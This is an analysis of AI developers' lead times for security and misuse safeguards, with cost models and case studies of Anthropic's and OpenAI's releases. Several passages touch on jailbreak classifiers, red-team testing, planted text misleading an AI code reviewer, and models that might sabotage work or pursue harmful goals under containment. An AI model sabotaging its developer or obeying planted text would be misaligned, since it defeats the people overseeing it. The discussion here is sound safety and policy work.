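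By security level 4 (SL4), a company would need soundproofed and shielded rooms. It would also restrict where staff travel and let them work remotely only from approved fixed locations. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that several of these measures have long lead times, especially the building work and the systems for managing risks from staff. Companies that might need this protection should plan the measures with long lead times now, even if they are years from using them. Because long lead times begin at SL4, a rule that required SL4 instead of SL5 could still cause a long delay.

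### How much security is enough?

The experts RAND consulted largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5, and the required build time depends on who is right. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough to keep out every attacker, in which case a developer already at SL3 has nothing left to build. Others claimed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. If so, a rule requiring protection against such an operation would be a permanent ban.

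Experts disagreed most about the measures that would hurt productivity. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless a company limited access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. They also disagreed about limiting how fast data can leave. Supporters thought a limit would prevent theft very effectively with little disruption to legitimate work. Critics thought it would severely harm that work and still not stop thieves. Thiergart and colleagues sided with the supporters and made the rate cap a backstop for their whole design.

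Experience with real attacks is unlikely to settle these disputes soon, because states keep their operations secret. National security experts told RAND that the public never hears of the vast majority of the most serious ones. A company that has seen no theft may have kept attackers out or failed to notice them. Nevo proposes having US intelligence and military hackers attack important AI systems every quarter, using undisclosed software flaws, physical break-ins and insiders' credentials. These tests would give better evidence than a checklist, but if the attacks failed, that would show only that the systems had withstood one state's hackers.

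A rule can avoid some of this by listing the measures a developer must take, so the developer knows what to build and when it has finished. If the rule instead demands a result, such as preventing theft by any state, the developer could complete everything in the draft standard and still face an argument about whether it may continue.

### Where the companies stand

Developers do not say which level they have reached, so the estimates are informal. In February 2024 Ladish guessed that most AI companies were between SL2 and SL3. In May 2025 Thiergart, drawing on her dealings with the companies, thought that most were completing SL2 and becoming solid at SL3. She thought a few of the most advanced might have begun some SL4 work, and that others were much further behind. The two estimates suggest an advance of less than one level in 15 months, on the easier part of the scale.

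Companies may have improved since then, but the evidence from 2026, which is indirect, doesn't suggest that any has reached SL5. In July Gekker and colleagues wrote that AI companies, governments and other organisations had yet to adopt systematic and lasting security practices, and that the gap between the use of AI and readiness to secure it was widening. In August RAND was still recommending prototypes. A developer that reached AI R&D-5 this month would probably still have to do most of the work for SL5.

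### What AI can speed up

AI could speed up the software work most. Nevo says the leading companies' codebases contain up to billions of lines, far more than people could check by hand. He wants government agencies to develop tools that audit code automatically, rewrite insecure parts and prove that important programs do what they should. Gekker and colleagues also think AI could help write secure code and audit systems at scale. If these methods work well, a task that would have taken a large team years might take months.

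AI may also help engineers design chips and check the designs. But a factory still has to make the chips, and builders still have to put up the walls. Vetting an employee involves interviewing people who know them. An AI system can draft a law that would give companies access to government records, but legislators still have to pass it. Once one of these steps is the slowest part, faster software work no longer shortens the build time.

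The developer might also have to do this work with older models, if a rule bars internal use of its best model as too dangerous until the safeguards are ready. If it used a model it did not fully trust, it would need to check the results for sabotage. Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers could plant text in code or data to mislead an AI reviewer into approving something harmful.

Attackers have the same AI tools. In May 2025 Thiergart pointed out that someone had just used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in Linux, the operating system on most servers. By August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra. Nevo expects attackers to adopt such tools sooner than defenders, who have to evaluate them, get approval and coordinate before changing an important system. Since RAND defines SL5 by the attackers it should stop, better attackers raise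 the standard a company has to meet. AI could therefore speed up each task but leave the company with more of them.

### Safeguards with no schedule

Protections against misuse are much quicker to build, because a developer can write and test most of them in its own software. For example, Anthropic released Fable 5 with new safeguards less than three months after restricting Mythos Preview for lack of them. A data centre secure against attacks by states takes years to build, but people can at least list most of its parts and estimate when they will be ready.

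Nobody can say how long it will take to produce evidence that a highly capable model is not pursuing harmful goals of its own. METR wrote in 2023 that the necessary scientific advances had no date, and Hubinger agreed that the test did not yet exist. Ladish thought that securing weights required no new fundamental science, only much more money and effort, whereas making AI systems safe in themselves would require researchers to do something no one had done before.

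Security has one problem that still needs research, which is how to screen incoming data for hidden attacks on AI models. But a rule that accepted the draft standard's interim measures could let work continue during that research.

Strong security might serve as a similar stopgap for a model with harmful goals, since many of the barriers against spies would also contain the model. The task force's draft does not yet include measures specifically for that threat. Thiergart thinks no system could indefinitely contain an AI far more capable than people, but strong containment could give people time to find a better solution. If a rule required evidence about the model's goals as well as SL5, a developer could have its data centre ready years ahead and still not know when it could resume work.

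## When does it pay a developer to build safeguards before the trigger?

A developer that builds a slow safeguard early may spend the money for nothing, because the trigger may never come. If the developer waits and the trigger does come, it has to stop work while it builds, or else change the rule. The cheapest choice depends on five quantities:

- c is the cost of preparing early.
- p is the chance that the trigger comes.
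- V is the total loss from the delay if the safeguard isn't ready. It covers lost sales, ground lost to competitors and whatever the developer then spends on building.
- K is the operating cost of working under the safeguard after activation.
- R is the cost of changing the rule, such as a damaged reputation, staff who resign or legal penalties.

The developer pays c whether or not the trigger comes, but pays the other costs only if it does. The expected cost is therefore c + pK for preparing, p(V + K) for waiting and then complying, and pR for changing the rule.

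In the following invented example, in billions of dollars, c is 2, p is 0.5, V is 24 and K is 6.

| Choice | Expected cost | If R = 3 | If R = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare early | c + pK | 5 | 5 |
| Wait, then stop and build | p(V + K) | 15 | 15 |
| Change the rule | pR | 1.5 | 6 |

The developer changes the rule if doing so costs $3 billion, but prepares if changing the rule costs $12 billion. It doesn't choose to stop in either case.

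Preparing is cheaper than waiting whenever c is less than pV. The operating cost doesn't affect the comparison, because a developer that complies pays it either way. In the example, pV is 12, so preparing would still be cheaper than waiting even if it cost nearly six times as much.

Preparing is cheaper than changing the rule only if R is greater than K + c/p, which is 10 here. The operating cost, K, matters because a developer that changes the rule never pays it. If R is 3 and K is 6, the developer would change the rule even if it got the finished safeguard for free. Making SL5 cheaper to build would therefore not be enough to get companies to use it if working under it remained very burdensome.

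The formula for changing the rule applies when the developer waits for the trigger. The developer could also change the rule earlier, when critics may be less alarmed. But it would then be certain to pay a cost it might otherwise have avoided, so changing the rule early makes sense only if it costs less than pR, which is $1.5 billion if R is 3.

### When stopping is the cheapest choice

A developer would choose to stop only if preparation had seemed not worthwhile (c > pV) and the rule is harder to change than to obey (R > V + K).

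Preparing early can look like a bad bet if the trigger seems unlikely. If p is only 0.05 and R is 40, with the other figures unchanged, preparing costs $2.3 billion, changing the rule costs $2 billion, and waiting and complying costs $1.5 billion. The developer therefore doesn't prepare, and if the trigger comes, it stops development. Preparing can also look bad if it is very expensive. If p is 0.5 but c is 15, preparing costs $18 billion and waiting costs $15 billion.

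A developer that estimated p correctly and followed this reasoning would rarely stop, because it would go unprepared and then comply only when p was below c/V, which is one in twelve with the original figures. Developers that underestimate p would stop more often. If p were 50% and the developer believed it was 5%, it would not prepare and would have a 50% chance of losing $30 billion. Spending $2 billion in advance would have reduced that loss to $6 billion.

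If there is no time left to prepare, the developer can only stop or change the rule, and it compares V + K with R. Even if some time is left, it may be too little to make preparing worthwhile. Suppose the lead time is 36 months, as in the earlier example, and the $24 billion loss builds up evenly over those months. With 12 months' warning, a developer that started at once would still lose $16 billion to the delay if the trigger were met, so preparing would have an expected cost of $13 billion. If R is 12, changing the rule has an expected cost of $6 billion. The same developer would have prepared with the full 36 months' warning, and it would need more than 33 months for preparing to be cheaper than changing the rule.

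### How far commercial incentives go

A company has reasons to protect its models even if no rule requires it. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish pointed out that the weights are extremely valuable intellectual property. He thought this incentive might get companies to SL3, and some to SL4, but not to SL5. In 2022 he and one colleague, both part-time, were Anthropic's whole security team. By early 2024 the team had a few dozen people and planned to double. Anthropic's 2023 policy may have caused some of that growth, but any AI company would want to keep out criminals and industrial spies.

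A safeguard protects trade secrets only while it is switched on, so the cost comparison can include this benefit as a reduction in K. If the protection outweighs the burden of working under the safeguard, as it probably does for most SL3 measures, the company will switch the safeguard on without waiting for a trigger.

SL5 costs far more. Ladish guessed that it would take about a third of an AI company's total budget, though he had little confidence in the figure. Spending that much might still not keep a state out. The United States spent more than $50 billion on the intellectual property behind its F-35 fighter, and China still stole many of the plans, partly by breaking into less secure contractors and working inward from there.

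The company would also receive only part of the benefit. If a state stole a model and used it to develop weapons, most of the harm would fall on people who had never done business with the company. Ladish called this a tragedy of the commons, in which the companies that pay for security fall behind those that don't.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, found a similar gap in a mathematical model of everyday failures, such as toxic output or unqualified advice. One company supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, which bear the cost of accidents. The supplier invests in safety before negotiating its fees, so it may capture only part of what a safer model is worth to its customers and may therefore invest too little. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, but the gap is probably wider for theft by states, because the victims of a stolen model may have no dealings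 with the developer, whereas a business that suffers from a chatbot's mistakes can offer to pay more for a better one.

Government contracts could make up some of the difference. According to ailabwatch, the only competitive advantage of adopting SL5 alone is that the company might become the government's favoured supplier. A few large contracts might justify an SL5 facility that runs finished models. The contracts would have to be worth much more to justify moving all of the company's research under SL5 restrictions.

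### How competitors change the costs

K and V depend largely on what other developers do. If a safeguard slows every company's research by 20%, each still loses time and revenue, but none falls behind the others. If only one company adopts it, that company also loses customers and researchers to its competitors. ailabwatch concludes that strong security requires coordination, and that companies don't plan to adopt SL5 without it.

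Coordination is difficult because a company's security is hard to see from outside. According to ailabwatch, a company can't simply demonstrate its security level even if it wants to. So each company will reasonably suspect that the others are cutting corners and expect a high K, whatever the others have promised.

A shared danger could give competitors a reason to slow down together. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising firms that can each develop at any speed, from a complete stop to racing at full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than a racing firm. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If that risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the firms can keep to a pace that safety research can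 match. If it is intermediate, either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

Two equally capable firms that have just reached the safety limit earn more by pacing together than by racing together only if

annual risk of disaster from racing > (1 − g)(α − β)

Here α − β is the yearly rate at which profits grow when both firms race, and g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of full racing speed. If profits would grow by 10% a year and safety research moves at half of full racing speed, the risk has to exceed 5% a year. This threshold counts only the firms' own profits. Owners who also cared about harm to everyone else would accept a slower pace at a lower risk.

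The simple cost comparison therefore overstates V when the danger is large and shared, because stopping also protects the developer's future profits and its competitor may stop too. But the firms in this analysis can respond to each other only if they see each other's progress. When Fudenberg and Koh let firms hide new capabilities until release, mutual restraint became harder to sustain, because a firm could build a larger lead before its competitor reacted. They also assume safety research advances by itself, so their result shows when firms would slow down but not when they would pay to prepare.

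### Targets that a company can reach

Karnofsky concluded from his work at Anthropic that a forcing function works best when its target is ambitious but achievable. He compared this to running, where someone aiming for a personal record will probably finish a race faster than someone aiming for a world record. Anthropic had met its goal of making models resist tricks for extracting help with certain weapons, but he saw no plausible way for it to achieve state-grade security in time without something like a pause.

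His point is easy to add to the cost comparison. Let q be the chance that a developer that starts now will finish in time. If it fails, it has spent c and still has to stop or change the rule. Preparing is then worthwhile only if

c < pq(M − K)

where M is whichever is smaller, V + K or R. In the original example with R at 12, the developer needs more than a two-in-three chance of finishing. If the rule were practically impossible to change, it would need only a one-in-six chance, because failure to prepare would cost so much more. A distant target therefore discourages preparation most when the developer can easily escape the rule.

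Karnofsky thinks the threat of a stop matters less than this formula implies. In his experience, most of the pressure came from everyone at the company knowing that the goal was public and that the company's leaders supported it. Protecting a model against misuse takes work from many departments with other priorities, and a public goal makes it harder for any of them to put that work off. Leaders can show their displeasure at a missed goal in performance reviews, without halting any training. If he is right, a policy can get a company to prepare even when R is low, provided the staff believe they can meet the target.

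Research on environmental rules partly supports him. *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?* (Hart, 2018), a review of that research, lists twelve conditions that make companies more likely to innovate in response to regulation. One is that at least some companies can see a promising technical way to comply at reasonable cost. California's 1990 requirement for zero-emission vehicles did not meet that condition, and led to a decade of lobbying and lawsuits but little new vehicle development.

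But companies are poor judges of what is achievable when they would have to pay for it. When the US government required power stations to install scrubbers, which remove pollutants from smoke, the industry predicted bankruptcies. Hart notes that the scrubbers turned out to be inexpensive. A rule limited to what companies said they could do might never have required them. An achievable target may also be too weak for the danger. For example, SL3 would not be sufficient against a state determined to steal a model, even if SL5 were out of reach.

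### US carmakers and the 1975 deadline

A regulator that relies on companies to prepare for a rule may be unable to enforce it. *Markets and regulatory hold-up problems* (Gersbach and Glazer, 1998) examines rules that work only if companies first make irreversible investments to reduce the cost of complying. A company may deliberately not invest, so that enforcement becomes too costly and the regulator has to abandon the rule. A developer that writes its own safety policy faces an even weaker check, because it decides both whether to invest and whether to drop the rule.

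US carmakers had a chance to do something similar in the 1970s. At the end of 1970 Congress ordered them to cut two pollutants, hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, by at least 90% in cars of the 1975 model year. In *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), a case about the deadline, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit described the requirement as an attempt to force technology forward. The Justice Department had already sued the four largest carmakers in 1969 for conspiring to delay emission controls.

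Congress made the rule hard to escape. William Ruckelshaus, the head of the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), could postpone the deadline by only one year, and only if companies had made every good-faith effort and the technology was still not available. He refused their requests in May 1972. The court sent the case back to him in February 1973 because it thought wrongly refusing a delay would do more damage than wrongly granting one. About 28% of American workers outside farming depended on the car industry for their livelihood.

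Two months later Ruckelshaus granted the year but attached conditions. The U.S. Senate's *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973) contains his reasoning. All the manufacturers said that catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases, could not yet meet the standard, but Ford and General Motors thought they could introduce them on a limited scale in 1975. Chrysler was reluctant to use them at all that year. Ruckelshaus set interim limits that he expected to require converters on all new passenger cars in California, about a tenth of the national market. The companies would gain experience in making converters, and a production failure would not stop car sales across the country.

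Carmakers put converters into production for the 1975 models, but Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, report that Congress postponed the 90% cut in hydrocarbons until 1980 and the cut in carbon monoxide until 1981. The deadline had made companies develop a technology they said was not ready, but lobbying still won them five or six more years to meet the original requirement.

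The same companies held out much longer against airbags. In 1970 a federal safety agency ordered carmakers to install automatic crash protection for front seats by July 1973, but airbags did not become compulsory for nearly 20 years. In *Experiments in technology forcing*, Gerard and Lave (2007) attribute the difference to politics and how regulators implemented the two rules, rather than to the cost or complexity of the technology. One reason, which Lee and colleagues report from their earlier work, is that the EPA needed an act of Congress to grant further delays, while the safety agency could postpone its own deadline. R was therefore lower for airbags, and carmakers had less reason to prepare.

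Lee and colleagues doubt that politics explains everything. They think Gerard and Lave treated each technology as finished once a company had introduced it, and overlooked how much work carmakers and their suppliers still had to do together. Demand also grew. General Motors offered airbags in the mid-1970s but sold only about 10,000 cars with them. By the late 1980s, carmakers began to fit airbags largely because customers had become more willing to pay for safety.

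Companies also judged the threat of enforcement differently. General Motors and Ford invested heavily in emission controls, but Chrysler may have held back because it did not expect regulators to enforce the law, according to a passage on Gerard and Lave's research quoted in *Regulator credibility*.

The case suggests that V and R can be linked. Carmakers would have lost a great deal by missing the deadline, which gave them a strong reason to prepare. But their workers and customers would have lost a great deal too, which made the government reluctant to enforce it. An AI developer whose models run much of the economy might also expect regulators to give way. The carmakers, though, knew the date of their deadline, and the rule applied to all of them. Honda and the maker of Mazda cars planned to sell large numbers of vehicles with engines that needed no converter, so they stood to gain if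 their competitors were not ready. An AI company that binds only itself cannot gain in this way.

### Waiting for cheaper safeguards

Developers have some good reasons to wait. A developer that constructs an SL5 building can't easily recover the money if the trigger never comes. Glazer and Lave (1994), in *How Regulations Can Succeed Where Taxes Do Not*, cite the rational incentive to delay irreversible investments as one reason fuel-economy rules improved American cars more than higher petrol prices did. Another reason to wait is that AI may soon do much of the security work more cheaply.

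In the invented example, suppose AI would cut the cost of preparing from $2 billion to $1 billion within a year, and the developer has just enough time to finish if it starts now. Waiting a year would save $1 billion but add a year to the delay, at an expected cost of $4 billion if p is 0.5 and the losses build up evenly. Waiting pays only if AI also shortens the build time by more than nine months.

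The developer can also do only part of the work early. ailabwatch advises starting with tasks that AI won't speed up much, which makes sense even when the trigger looks unlikely. If the trigger has a 5% chance of being reached, spending $2 billion to avoid a $24 billion loss is a bad bet. But suppose the first $200 million, spent on designing the building and specifying the chips, would shorten the delay by a year. That would save $8 billion if the trigger is reached, or $400 million on average. A developer that wouldn't pay for full preparation should still pay for this part, as long as it would stop at the trigger rather than change the rule.

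### Values, staff and the decision to declare a trigger

A company's leaders may care about the harm a stolen or misused model would do to other people. In the example with R at 3, preparing becomes the cheapest choice if they would give up more than $7 billion to avoid the harm from going ahead without the safeguard. But even leaders who care a lot may see little to gain from holding back if they believe a competitor would soon cause the same harm anyway.

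Employees can influence this decision in either direction. They may resign or protest when a company weakens its rule, which raises R. Karnofsky began pressing for Anthropic's change in February 2025 and needed a year of hard work to get it, so even a voluntary policy can be hard to revise. Staff may also dislike slow approvals and isolated computers enough to leave for a competitor, which raises K. Which effect is larger depends on whom the company has hired and could change as it grows.

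Under a voluntary policy, the developer itself decides whether the trigger has come, so p also depends on the developer's judgment, not only on the technology as the comparison assumes. When test results are unclear, the developer has a financial reason to conclude that its model is still below the threshold. Finishing the safeguard early weakens that incentive. In the original example, if the developer cannot change the rule, having the safeguard ready reduces its loss from declaring the trigger from $30 billion to $6 billion.

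## What happened when the safeguards could be finished in time?

Anthropic had its first demanding set of safeguards in place before it knew whether it needed them. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 standard, which it required for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not concluded that Opus 4 could do this, but it could no longer rule it out, which was enough under its policy to apply the standard.

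### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

The work had begun by October 2024, when Anthropic wrote in its log of policy changes that its teams were building the protections against misuse and that many of the planned security measures were already in place. The first version of the policy dates from September 2023. If nobody started before then, the head start was between seven and 20 months.

Early in 2025, Anthropic decided to launch its next top model under ASL-3 safeguards, even if it had not yet established that the model needed them. Its tests had put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, well below the weapons threshold, but the model had improved on some related tasks. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company wanted to have the protections ready before its policy might require them, and it expected to need practice with them. The next top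 model, Opus 4, did clearly better on the weapons tests, and some outside testers reported that it behaved differently in kind from any model they had tried. The misuse filters were ready by then, and as far as anyone outside can tell, neither the release nor any training run had to wait for them.

Even if Anthropic had finished the new safeguards late, the delay might not have stopped every release. Anthropic launched a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, alongside Opus 4 and judged that Sonnet 4 did not come near the threshold, so it could have sold Sonnet 4 under the older protections while it finished the new ones.

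The filters are classifiers, separate language models that read what users ask and what Claude answers, and block answers that would help with a weapon. Anthropic wrote down which uses were prohibited, which were acceptable but close to prohibited ones, and which were harmless. It then generated artificial examples of each and trained the classifiers to tell them apart. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Anthropic aimed them at "universal jailbreaks", prompting tricks that reliably get past a model's safeguards across many questions, because someone making a weapon needs extended help and gains little from a single fact.

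Before Opus 4 came out, Anthropic put the classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and paid outside researchers to break them. This and other testing found a few jailbreaks that might have worked, which the company found ways to fix. Testing classifiers on an older model lets engineers improve them while the next model is still in training. Some of the work can also be done after launch. When someone finds a new jailbreak, Anthropic has a model write many variations of it and retrains the classifiers on them, a process it expects to take days to weeks.

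Karnofsky, who was advising the company on its policy, thinks researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the policy demanded resistance to jailbreaks. But people other than researchers did much of the work. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the systems that serve customers, make them efficient, and adjust those systems whenever the classifiers changed. Other staff responded to customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decided who should be exempt, and made sure partners offering Claude on their own platforms ran the same classifiers.

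Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. An employee who wants access to the weights needs a physical security key, a stated reason and a second person's approval, and the access soon expires. Staff computers can run only approved software. Anthropic also introduced an early version of the cap on outbound data that the SL5 Task Force recommends. In May 2025 it called these limits preliminary and expected them to become tight enough to hinder a thief only "over time". About 5.2% of its employees worked on security, just inside the 5 to 10% it had anticipated in the policy.

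Anthropic judged in February 2026 that it had put ASL-3 in place on its own and "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". It gave no figure, and describing ASL-3 as manageable helped its argument at the time that higher levels would be far harder. But details it published in 2025 support this judgment. In tests, the classifiers added only a moderate amount of computing, and the company thought its new code-review rules did not slow engineers significantly. Karnofsky, however, is unsure whether resistance to jailbreaks on a few topics deserved so much effort, and he worries that the focus on weights and outbound data drew people away from duller but more broadly useful security work.

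Anthropic may also have been paying the operating cost before it had to. Nine months after the launch, it still could not show that the danger from such models was high, even though it had supported a large laboratory trial to find out. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. Anthropic had reserved the right to switch ASL-3 off if further tests cleared Opus 4, but it kept the protections. It also kept this part of its policy when it dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, lists ASL-3 protections for models past the chemical and biological thresholds among the commitments Anthropic still makes regardless of what its competitors do.

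### A late change to the security standard

Eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that it was about to declare met.

Version 2.1 of the policy, from March 2025, listed Anthropic's own employees among the potential thieves the standard had to stop. In a footnote, Anthropic promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It rewrote the footnote on 14 May. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still lists employees in its main text, but the footnote now excludes any insider who has access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access.

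ailabwatch charged that Anthropic had added the exception at the last minute, presumably because it had to meet the standard and could not meet the old one. It thought the exception probably covered many people. It also pointed out that outsiders can usually hack an insider and use that person's access, so a company that is vulnerable to many of its insiders is vulnerable to many other attackers as well. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised similar objections the day after the launch. He could not tell how many employees the change affected, because Anthropic had not explained which systems it meant, but he thought it might be a large share of the technical staff.

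Anthropic called the revision minor. It reasoned that the danger from weapons comes from many people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak is more likely than a theft to make this happen. It added that relatively few employees could steal the weights. At AI R&D-4, the lower of its two thresholds for automated research, it mainly worried about a model sabotaging the company from inside. Greenblatt replied that someone might steal a model for other reasons and that the model could then spread widely. He also noted that ASL-3 has to be sufficient until a model reaches the next threshold, and by then the model might be speeding up AI research considerably.

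According to Karnofsky, people inside Anthropic disagreed about what the standard meant. Some believed it required stopping even skilled technical employees with authorised access to the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time Anthropic had. Others believed it was never meant to stop such people. He thinks Anthropic probably met the standard on this second reading, even without the limits on outbound data.

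The two versions of the policy support part of each account. The change came late, and it was larger than "minor" suggests. The old standard required protection against an engineer with access to the weights and no ties to a foreign state, and the new one does not. But in the old footnote Anthropic promised to deal only with "most" insider risk, so employees could have disagreed in good faith about how much protection it required against that engineer. Neither version shows whether Anthropic would have missed the old standard.

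If Anthropic would have fallen short of the earlier standard, its policy called for a quick substitute or, failing that, a stop to training equally capable models. Greenblatt suggested ways Anthropic might have complied anyway, such as using temporary measures that were too expensive to keep, or deleting any copies of the weights outside its most secure storage until the rule changed. So Anthropic finished ASL-3 in time by the standard in force on launch day, but possibly not by the one in force two weeks earlier. If it did not meet the earlier standard, it avoided a delay by amending a footnote, which drew some criticism, and it counts as a developer with a very low R in the cost comparison.

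The argument about who counts as an insider continued. Another critic's best interpretation was that Anthropic counts employees of the companies that supply its computing power as insiders, and those companies' executives as sophisticated insiders. The critic thought this stretched the meaning of "insider" a long way. If that interpretation is right, the new footnote excludes some people who have never worked for Anthropic.

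### OpenAI's "High" models

OpenAI first applied its release requirement for "High" models to biology in July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer. OpenAI wrote in the system card, its report on the model's tests and safeguards, that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It treated the model as High as a precaution.

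The safeguards were running at launch. An automated filter picked out conversations about biology, and a second model checked whether the answer was dangerous. OpenAI had put a similar monitor on its o3 and o4-mini models in April, three months before the launch, and had warned in June that it expected its coming models to reach High. Like Anthropic, it had tried out its safeguards on models that did not yet need them, and there is no sign that the safeguards delayed the launch.

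OpenAI did delay one model in July 2025, but for tests. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release of a model with publicly downloadable weights because the company wanted to examine the risks further. OpenAI released it about three weeks late, after it had tried retraining the model for harmful purposes and concluded that the retrained model still did not reach High capability. A developer can add a filter to its own service after launch, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, so OpenAI had good reason to assess the risks before release.

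In February 2026 GPT-5.3-Codex, which writes software, became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The company was again acting as a precaution. Paying ChatGPT users could use the model on the first day, but developers who wanted to build it into their own products had to wait while OpenAI worked out how to give them access safely. That wait was the closest either launch came to a delay for missing safeguards.

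OpenAI's security requirements were also unlikely to delay anything. ailabwatch found the standard for High models so vague that outsiders would struggle to tell whether the company met it. OpenAI had not specified which attackers the measures were meant to stop, and ailabwatch thought they sounded like SL2 or slightly better. Anthropic's standard, by contrast, was specific enough for critics to notice when it changed.

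### Holding back Mythos Preview

In its April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it was not putting the model on general sale because of a "large increase in capabilities". The danger was the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. In the announcement, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic said that before selling such models to everyone it needed safeguards that were better at detecting and blocking their most dangerous outputs. It planned to try the new safeguards on a less risky Opus model first. Anthropic repeated the condition when it launched Opus 4.8 in late May (9to5Mac, 2026).

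No rule seems to have forced Anthropic to make this choice. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic listed advanced hacking as an ability to keep studying, but set no threshold or required safeguards for it. It mentioned restricted access and phased release only as options to consider.

Anthropic also held Mythos Preview back so that defenders could find and fix software flaws before attackers had a similar model. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about 50 organisations that maintain important software, and they found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic might have given these organisations a few weeks' lead even if the safeguards had been finished, so the whole wait can't be attributed to the safeguards.

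Most other work continued in the meantime. DataNorth's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity* reports that Anthropic's staff had already been using the model for weeks to search for flaws, and had found one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. At the start of June the company extended access to about 150 more organisations. It also released two Opus models. The model it eventually released to the public was a successor to Mythos Preview, usually as capable or somewhat more so, at less than half the price. Anthropic has not published when it trained the successor, but it has mentioned no halt. Its scientists used Mythos 5, the version without the full safeguards, to design proteins for possible drugs and to run a genomics project for more than a week.

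On 2 June, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet produced the safeguards needed for a general release. Seven days later, it released Fable 5 to everyone and said its safeguards were robust enough.

Engineers probably didn't build the safeguards in that week. Anthropic had been working on them for months, and they extended classifiers it already ran on other models. More likely, Anthropic relaxed one of its requirements. On 2 June it had said the difficulty was making safeguards both strong and precise. The ones it launched were strong but imprecise, and they sent most questions about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones, to the weaker Opus 4.8. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic says it wanted to release Fable safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards".

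Anthropic's 2025 policy had listed this method as an interim measure for when the proper safeguards were late. It took less time to build but disrupted users more. The disruption was modest overall, because Opus 4.8 took over in fewer than 5% of sessions, but it mostly affected biologists and security researchers.

The broad filters did well in testing. Outside researchers spent more than 1,000 hours trying to find a universal jailbreak for a reward and did not find one, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. But only three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut out everyone, beginning the 19-day suspension.

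The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) links the order to a jailbreak. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. According to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*, the government lifted the controls after Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered officials more early access. The public waited 63 days for Anthropic to be satisfied with the safeguards, used the model for three days, and then waited another 19 days for the government. The order also went further than Anthropic's own restriction, because it barred some of the company's employees from using the models.

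The first wait probably lost Anthropic little business. Anthropic expected many other companies to need six to 12 months to produce models of the same class, so few customers could have found an equivalent elsewhere. A developer whose competitors were a month behind would have risked losing much more business in the same nine weeks.

### Delays that outsiders cannot see

| Case | Work under way by | Trigger | What is known to have waited |
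|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3, Claude Opus 4 | October 2024 | May 2025 | Nothing |
| OpenAI's High in biology, ChatGPT agent | April 2025 | July 2025 | Nothing |
| OpenAI's High in cybersecurity, GPT-5.3-Codex | Not known | February 2026 | Access for outside developers' products |
| Anthropic's Mythos Preview | May 2025, when it launched its first ASL-3 classifiers | April 2026 (no formal threshold) | General release, for 63 days |

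None of these waits was longer than a typical gap between releases, and neither company is known to have stopped training in any of the four cases. This is only limited reassurance, because most of the safeguards were filters against misuse, and a missing filter delays release but not training. Of the safeguards in these cases, only the ASL-3 security standard is known to have been able to stop a training run, and Anthropic changed that standard eight days before the launch.

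Developers rarely announce a release date and then abandon it, so outsiders seldom see a delay. Opus 4 might have been ready weeks before its filters were, and nobody outside Anthropic would know. Delays that early work prevented are even harder to see. If Anthropic had started on ASL-3 only when Opus 4's results came in, and had needed the same seven months or more, it would have had to hold the model back until about December 2025 or find a substitute.

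When a model launches on schedule, therefore, only people inside the company can tell whether a rule made the developer prepare or required only what it would have done anyway. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks without something very much like the earlier version of its policy, which he worked to replace.

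## What happened when the safeguards could not be finished in time?

Anthropic had ASL-3 ready about when it needed it, but it never fully defined the next level. In March 2025 it named two thresholds beyond which a model would need more than ASL-3. AI R&D-5 was the ability to dramatically accelerate AI research, and CBRN-4 was the ability to substantially help a moderately resourced state programme develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Karnofsky, people generally took this to mean that Anthropic would have to protect such a model's weights from state-backed thieves, and perhaps make the model resist jailbreaks by states too. In February 2026 he wrote that the company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing these thresholds within two years.

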